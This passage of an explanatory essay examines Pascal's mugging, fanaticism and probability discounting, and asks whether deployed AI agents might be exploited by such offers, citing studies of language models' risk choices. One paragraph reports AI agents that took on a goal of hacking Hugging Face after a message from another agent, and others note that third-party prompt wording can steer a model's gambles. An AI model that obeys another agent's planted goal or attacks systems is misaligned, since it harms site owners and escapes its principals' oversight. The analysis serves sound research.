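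Beckstead and Thomas propose a repair called tail discounting. The agent orders the outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends except to break ties. An outcome is extreme at the top if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold. Splitting the ten years into versions no longer matters, because the chance of getting one of them or something better is generally well above one in a million.

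However, this repair makes the exact threshold extremely important. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives counts as no better than a chance of creating one life if the first probability is just below the threshold and the second is just above it, however close the two are.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose a driver ignores a one-in-two-million risk of death on every trip. Over 50,000 trips, the chance of dying is about 2.5%. A defender of ignoring tiny probabilities can reply that the driver should apply the threshold to a lifetime of driving instead of each trip. Kosonen considers a similar reply in which people look at the difference they make together. But both replies require a rule for which decisions to combine, since almost any risk is large if one combines enough cases.

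Kosonen considers money pumps a particularly difficult challenge for probability discounting. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. Probability discounting makes such a pump possible because it violates independence.

Suppose an agent values every dollar equally and ignores chances below 1%. It holds a ticket that pays $10,000 if it wins two draws, with a 1-in-4 chance in the first and a 1-in-50 chance in the second. The overall chance is 0.5%, so the agent considers the ticket worthless. For $1, a trader offers to replace it with a ticket that pays $100 if the agent wins the first draw. The new ticket is worth $25 to the agent, so it accepts.

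If the agent wins the first draw, it has $100 for certain. The trader now offers, for another $1, to swap this for entry to the second draw. A 2% chance of $10,000 is above the threshold and has an expected value of $200, so the agent accepts again. It is now in the same position as if it had kept its original ticket, except that it is $2 poorer. If the agent loses the first draw, it has paid $1 and gained nothing.

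An agent that looks ahead would refuse the first trade, but a trader can exploit its foresight too. Suppose the agent starts with the $100 ticket and knows that it will be offered a swap if it wins the first draw. It foresees that it will accept, which leaves it with an overall chance of 0.5% that it now considers worthless. It would therefore pay $5 to remove the later offer, although it could keep the $100 for free by declining the swap.

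Kosonen considers resolute choice as a reply, where the agent makes a plan at the start and sticks to it. The agent buys the $100 ticket and refuses the second trade. This avoids the pump, but the agent must turn down a gamble that it prefers at that point.

Unbounded maximizers have a similar problem, as the forum post *against difference making risk aversion* points out. Suppose an agent has just played the St. Petersburg game. Any prize it wins is finite, so it would pay a fee to exchange the prize for a second game. Before playing, it could have swapped the first game for the second at no cost. Money pumps are therefore not a decisive reason to prefer maximizing to discounting.

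Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way to ignore small probabilities, including tail discounting, either leads back to similar long-shot gambles or makes preferences circular. Letting the threshold vary with context does not avoid this problem.

### Allowing for one's own mistakes

Pascal might instead keep the small probabilities but trust his estimates of them less. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue with this suggestion. In it, Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is looking for expected-utility maximizers and that his estimates of their honesty may be wrong.

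Suppose half the muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal can only guess which kind he has met. Whatever he guesses, the true chance averages about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger promises enough happy days to make the expected gain 1.5 utils according to Pascal's guess. If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which have a true expected value of about 0.75 utils, so he should refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which have a true expected value of over 7,500 utils. He should therefore plan to pay the muggers who seem less trustworthy.

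In a more realistic model, Pascal has some ability to judge muggers, but his estimates can be wrong by several orders of magnitude. If he estimates a chance of 10⁻¹², he should divide it by 225. This protects him from a mugger who offers an apparent 100-fold return, but not from one who offers a 1,000-fold return. Larger errors justify a larger correction, but the correction is always finite, so a large enough promise overcomes it. Russell's method therefore does not solve Pascal's mugging, though it may be useful for assessing speculative charitable projects, where nobody adjusts the promised benefit to exploit the donor.

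### The deathbed tickets

Beckstead and Thomas argue that there is no comfortable solution. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than 10⁻²¹, and dies that night.

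Each swap seems worthwhile, but making all of them seems disastrous. An agent is reckless if it would give up any sure good for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough one. It is timid if it would sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. An agent that is never timid finds every swap attractive in a series that can lead from certainty to any probability above zero. By transitivity, it must then prefer the last ticket to the first, which makes it reckless. An agent can avoid both timidity and recklessness only by giving up transitivity.

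How many swaps an agent makes depends on its decision rule. An expected-utility maximizer that values every year equally is reckless and never stops swapping, because each swap multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. An agent that values x years at x/(x + 100) is timid and stops after five swaps, with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years.

An agent that values every year equally but ignores chances below one in a million is timid only near that threshold. It stops after 13,808 swaps, when its chance of surviving the night is just above one in a million and another swap would take it below. Ignoring tiny probabilities protects the agent from muggers whose claims are improbable enough, but it still takes terrible gambles with probabilities just above the threshold.

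Ordinary risk aversion doesn't prevent recklessness either, unless it is strong enough to make utility bounded. An agent with non-transitive preferences could prefer each ticket to the one before it, but still prefer the first ticket to the last. The agent would then pay to swap the last ticket for the first and start again.

Timidity also makes choices depend on things the agent can't affect. Suppose a small project would create n lives with probability q, and a large one would create a trillion times as many with probability p, which is more than a trillion times q. The large project is obviously better. Now suppose that, whichever project the agent chooses, n other lives will exist in a distant galaxy if and only if the large project would succeed. Counting everyone, the small project leads to n lives with probability p + q, while the large project leads to vastly more lives with probability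 p. In some cases like this, a timid agent doesn't prefer the large project, because p is very slightly lower than p + q.

Recklessness leads to an obsession with infinite value. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward beats any sure good, the same chance of an infinite reward must too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilization that could build an excellent finite utopia but keeps spending nearly everything on research into infinite value, despite being almost certain that such value is impossible. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* adds that it would be suspiciously convenient if the chances of infinite value always cancelled out exactly.

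Uncertainty about which theory is right may not help. If an agent maximizes a weighted sum of a bounded and an unbounded utility function, the sum is unbounded even if the unbounded function gets very little weight. Beckstead and Thomas see this as a possible reason to reject that way of combining theories.

### Could it be right to pay?

Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on saving one person from malaria for certain or on research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. He argues that the research is better, however small the chance. Most people find this absurd, but he points out that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. For example, many people in one study considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

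Wilkinson also objects that bounded utility can reverse an agent's choices when only the scale of the outcomes changes. An agent that values saving x lives at x/(x + 100) prefers a 90% chance of saving two people to saving one for certain, but prefers saving 1,000 people for certain to a 90% chance of saving 2,000.

The argument he finds most compelling concerns the ancient Indus Valley. For an agent that rejects fanaticism, there is some small sure benefit that it would not give up for a tiny chance of any reward, however large. Suppose this agent judges its options by the total value of all history, and is very uncertain how much good or bad the Indus civilization contained. The small benefit helps the total reach a given level only if the total would otherwise just miss it. The gamble might produce a reward large enough to make up even a very big shortfall. With enough uncertainty about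 the past, the gamble gives the total a better chance of reaching any given level than the sure benefit does.

A widely accepted principle called stochastic dominance then implies that the agent should prefer the gamble. But the agent also knows that if archaeologists discovered exactly what had happened, it would no longer prefer the gamble, whatever they found. Wilkinson considers this irrational and thinks fanaticism is easier to accept.

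*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that fanatics have the same problem. Suppose a fanatic can choose between two independent St. Petersburg games, and the second pays slightly more for each number of tosses. The second is better by stochastic dominance. But any prize it pays is finite, so once the fanatic learns the amount, they would rather have the first game, still unplayed. The fanatic therefore prefers the second game while knowing that any result would reverse that preference. If it is irrational to prefer an option one is certain to stop preferring, fanaticism is irrational too, so the premises of Wilkinson's argument can't all be true.

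Russell does not conclude that fanaticism is false. He finds a similar problem in the argument about distant galaxies, which assumes that unaffected lives should never change which option is better. If only the number of happy lives matters, this assumption contradicts stochastic dominance in St. Petersburg games. It is consistent when limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the limited version still supports fanaticism. But Russell doubts there is a good reason to accept the limited version and not the general one.

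## Does the problem matter for AI systems that are actually built?

Yudkowsky's 2007 argument concerned an AI whose code multiplies probabilities by utilities. Today's leading AI systems contain no such code. Their developers start with a language model, a network that learns to predict text, and train it further to follow instructions, solve problems and carry out tasks on a computer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that giving a very capable AI a flawed decision theory could be disastrous, and cited Pascal's mugging as an illustration. But developers don't directly give a trained system any decision theory, and there are several reasons to think the problem doesn't arise for it.

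### Too much to compute

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, point out that nobody explicitly designs language models to maximize expected payoff. The way the models choose emerges from a mixture of text prediction, instruction training, human ratings and practice at mathematics. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that any machine could maximize a realistic utility function, because the number of possible outcomes grows so fast as more variables interact that no physical computer could evaluate them all. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, argues that expected utility theory suits AI systems only in narrow "small worlds".

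A trained system will probably never face the infinite sums in de Blanc's theorem, because a program that considers a thousand hypotheses gets a finite total. But an agent doesn't have to search for extreme hypotheses to be mugged, because the mugger describes one to it. Pascal, in Bostrom's story, considers two outcomes and does one multiplication. An agent also doesn't have to calculate 3↑↑↑↑3 to know that it is enormous.

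Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, discusses a stronger version of the objection, which says that if exact maximization takes too much computation, an agent can't even behave as if it were maximizing, because behaving that way would solve the same intractable problem. Bales replies that maximizing is feasible for an agent that divides the world into few enough possibilities, and that other agents might approximate it. An agent can represent a mugging with only two possibilities, that the mugger delivers and that he doesn't.

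Heylighen also argues that language models have no drives of their own and take their goals from users' prompts. But other parties can write prompts too. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) mentions an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The goal came from another AI agent, not from a human. The incident shows that a message from a third party can redirect an agent, though it was not a Pascal's mugging.

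### Bounded rewards and learned goals

In reinforcement learning, a program scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The reward might be 1 for a solved problem and 0 for a failure. An agent that cared only about a finite or suitably discounted sum of such rewards would have bounded utility, as AIXI does in its usual form.

However, a limit on the training reward doesn't necessarily limit what the agent learns to value. Levine notes that agents often don't adopt their training reward as their goal, especially when used in conditions that differ from training. Suppose a chess program plays one game at a time and gets a reward of 1 for each win. It might learn to care only about winning the current game, which is a bounded goal. Or it might learn to care about the total number of games it ever wins, which Bales gives as an example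 of a utility function with no built-in limit. Both goals lead to the same moves during training, but only the program that cares about its total would be interested in a mugger's promise of 3↑↑↑↑3 wins.

This shows that a learned goal could be unbounded, but not that any existing system has such a goal. Training never includes an outcome with 3↑↑↑↑3 of anything, so an agent's response to an offer that large depends on how it generalizes from much smaller outcomes.

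### Learning to refuse

An agent that meets muggers during training loses five dollars whenever it pays and gets nothing back. Reinforcement learning then makes payment less likely, however much the muggers promise, because an unkept promise adds nothing to the reward. This is an advantage over an agent that calculates expected utilities. Such an agent might estimate the muggers' honesty by Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of a first success after n failures at 1/(n + 2). After a million broken promises, it would still give the next mugger about a one-in-a-million chance of keeping his promise, far more than the 10⁻¹⁶ that was enough to make Pascal hand over his wallet.

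It is less clear how far the trained refusal extends. An agent that has learned to turn down strangers who claim magic powers may still act on a research proposal or charitable appeal that also offers a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

Choosing a general policy might also help. A commenter replying to the forum post *mhampton's shortform* thinks Pascal's mugging is worth coordinating against, because a stranger can quickly get rich by lying if everyone pays. A reply in the forum thread *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* suggests that a maximizer could probably avoid the mugging if its decision rule better accounted for strategic interactions, but calls this speculation and offers no concrete proposal.

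A policy of refusal makes sense against threats, since there is little point in threatening someone who never pays. It works less well against promises. Suppose an agent with unbounded utility expects to meet a billion muggers, each of whom wants 1 util, promises 10¹⁸ utils and has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest. Paying them all costs 10⁹ utils and has an expected benefit of

10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 10¹¹ utils.

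The policy of paying every mugger is therefore as attractive as a single payment. If the policy drew in more liars and reduced the share of honest muggers, larger promises could make up for that.

Bales gives such an agent a better reason to refuse. If someone offers it infinite value for £100, giving the money to a probable liar is plausibly not the best way to pursue infinite value. This may be enough for the agent to refuse the mugger, but it would then spend the £100 on some other remote chance of infinite value instead of an ordinary good.

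An agent can therefore chase long shots even without a mugger. Bales imagines an AI that is designed to promote wellbeing and considers suffering worse in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people and accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it, however small. The forum post *Fanaticism in AI* argues that a preference for long shots is plausible in AI systems. Learning to distrust strangers would not correct this, because the agent would find the long shots itself.

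### Does competence push agents towards maximizing?

Training might produce expected-utility maximizers even if developers don't intend it to. Levine notes that money pumps can exploit agents with circular preferences, so competition may select for agents that behave like maximizers. Bales examines a strong version of this argument, in which advanced AI will satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms because a money pump can exploit any agent that violates them.

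Bales finds that nobody has produced a money pump against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, a 0.1% risk, or any smaller risk. This may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss. The wellbeing AI violates continuity in this way. An agent with finite but unbounded utility satisfies all four axioms, as long as each gamble has finitely many outcomes. Paying Bostrom's mugger will almost certainly lose money, but the loss isn't guaranteed. Pressure to avoid sure losses could therefore eliminate an agent's circular preferences without making it any less willing to pay muggers.

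Bales also doubts that advanced AI will avoid every money pump. Company boards operate under strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A money pump only does harm if somebody knows the agent's preferences and can exploit them. Swindlers have other methods, such as false information, which work on perfectly consistent agents too. Consistency also takes computation and development effort that might be more useful elsewhere. Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid money pumps may push AI towards approximating a maximizer, especially in situations it is likely to encounter, but won't necessarily bring it very close.

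Predicting whether an AI would pay a mugger requires knowing its probabilities and utilities, not just that it maximizes expected utility. Bales points out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back could value each item most at the time they receive it. An agent that always pays muggers and one that never does can therefore both count as maximizers.

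### How language models choose between gambles

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to infer utility functions from language models' choices. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They fitted a utility function to each model's answers, then asked about lotteries over outcomes. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes, and circular preferences were rarer, appearing in less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

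The same study included questions about different quantities of various goods, including human lives, and a logarithmic curve often fitted the answers very well. Taken literally, this curve is an unbounded utility function. Suppose an agent values N lives at ln N, gives the mugger a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, and would lose 0.1 utils by paying. A promise of 3↑↑4 lives is worth only about 0.0008 utils, because the logarithm of 3↑↑4 is about 8 trillion. But a promise of 3↑↑5 lives is worth vastly more than the payment. However, the curve was fitted only to the quantities in the questions, and there is no evidence that it continues to such extremes.

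Evidence also conflicts on whether models have coherent preferences at all. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested seven models on trade-offs specific to AI systems and found coherent preferences in only 4 of 48 combinations of model and category (8.3%).

Ge and colleagues compared 20 models with 360 people and with a hypothetical agent that always maximizes expected payoff. They used three pairs of gambles, presented as gains or losses, in different orders and with different requests for an explanation. One pair offered a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4, with expected values of 0.7 and 0.8. The choices of leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, correlated with the payoff maximizer's choices at 0.86 to 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical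 reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) also found that reasoning before answering made models more consistent with the axioms. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in more detail by having it choose between a gamble and a sure amount of money. They varied the sure amount and the size and probability of the gamble's prize. The model switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure amount. It weighted prizes nearly in proportion to their probabilities and valued money almost linearly, much as Pascal does when he agrees to the mugger's terms.

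Two other results from this study make it harder to predict how the model would treat a mugger. The model strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, even when the expected values matched, so it might refuse an offer from a stranger of unknown honesty. Its choices also changed a lot with the wording of the prompt. It almost never gambled when asked to simulate fear, but when asked to simulate anger, it sometimes gambled even though the sure amount was worth more. Someone who can write part of a model's prompt may therefore be able to influence its choices without promising an astronomical payoff.

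Not all models are this close to maximizing. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) tried to fit models' choices with prospect theory, a description of human choice in which people distort probabilities and give losses extra weight. The theory did not reliably describe two of the smaller models. It fitted larger models better, but their aversion to losses was unstable.

None of this shows how models treat probabilities as small as those in Pascal's mugging. The lowest probability in the gambles used by Ge and colleagues is 10%, a quadrillion times greater than Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶. A model could multiply correctly at 10% and still dismiss any probability below one in a billion, or fail to distinguish 10⁻¹⁶ from 10⁻³⁰.

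### Has anyone mugged a language model?

No published experiment appears to have tested Pascal's mugging itself on a language model. In the closest study, *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game, which people typically offer only a small amount to play. They warn that a model's answer can look cautious even if the model doesn't make decisions in a human-like way.

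One reason for this could be that the game is centuries old and widely discussed, so a model may have learned the usual answer from its training text. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal poll of models on other decision puzzles, suggests the same explanation for the models' unanimous answers. Similarly, a model that explains in a chat, where it has no money at stake, why nobody should pay Pascal's mugger may only be repeating what philosophers have written.

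Models can behave differently when they have to manage money over many decisions. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had models play slot machines and found that they chased their losses. The models went bankrupt much more often when they could set their own bets. Chasing losses is a different failure from paying a mugger, but it suggests that models that answer sensibly about single lotteries won't necessarily act sensibly.

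Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent a budget and an unrelated task, then interrupting its work with a message from a stranger who asks for money and promises to save lives in return. They would vary the number of lives from ten to 3↑↑↑↑3 and record how often the agent pays. Paying more often as the number grew would be evidence of the weakness Yudkowsky described, whereas paying equally often at every number would show only that the agent is gullible.

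### A cutoff based on malfunction

Developers could also build in a defence without waiting for such a test. Razdan's *Bounding the Long Tail* proposes that an agent ignore any outcome less probable than a malfunction in its own reasoning or perception. A well-designed system with a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of being badly mistaken about its situation would treat the mugger's 10⁻¹⁶ probability as zero. This is a form of probability discounting in which the threshold depends on the agent's reliability rather than being chosen arbitrarily. The preprint contains no experiment and leaves simulations with deceptive actors to future work.

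Razdan argues that a malfunction always explains the evidence for a very improbable hypothesis better than the hypothesis itself does. If the mugger seems to tear a hole in the sky, the agent's camera has probably failed. But evidence can make a hypothesis credible even if its probability starts below the cutoff. Suppose a lottery draws a 12-digit number at random. Each number has a probability of 10⁻¹², which is below the cutoff, yet an agent that reads the result in a newspaper should believe it, because a malfunction that made it see a random number would be very unlikely to produce that particular one.

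One objection is that the agent might ignore real but rare disasters, such as a nuclear meltdown. Razdan replies that most catastrophic risks are far more probable than a malfunction, and that engineers can assess the others separately with a different threshold. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that people routinely take precautions against one-in-a-million risks. An agent with a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ would still consider these risks, because their probability is 10,000 times higher than the cutoff.

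But 10⁻¹⁰ may be far too optimistic. Razdan counts hallucinations and malicious deception as malfunctions, and an agent that reads messages from strangers will encounter deception much more often than once in ten billion decisions. If it is badly misled once in 10,000 decisions, its cutoff rises to 10⁻⁴, and it ignores one-in-a-million risks. Less reliable agents would therefore ignore more real dangers. Even a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ could be too high for a widely used system. If each action has a 10⁻¹¹ chance of causing a disaster, the system would ignore that risk every time, but a trillion actions would cause about ten disasters.

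Razdan suggests that a group of agents could use a lower threshold, because a majority of independent agents would rarely malfunction at once. This would work for agents that fail for unrelated reasons. But copies of the same language model share their training and probably many of their weaknesses, so a message that deceives one may well deceive the majority.
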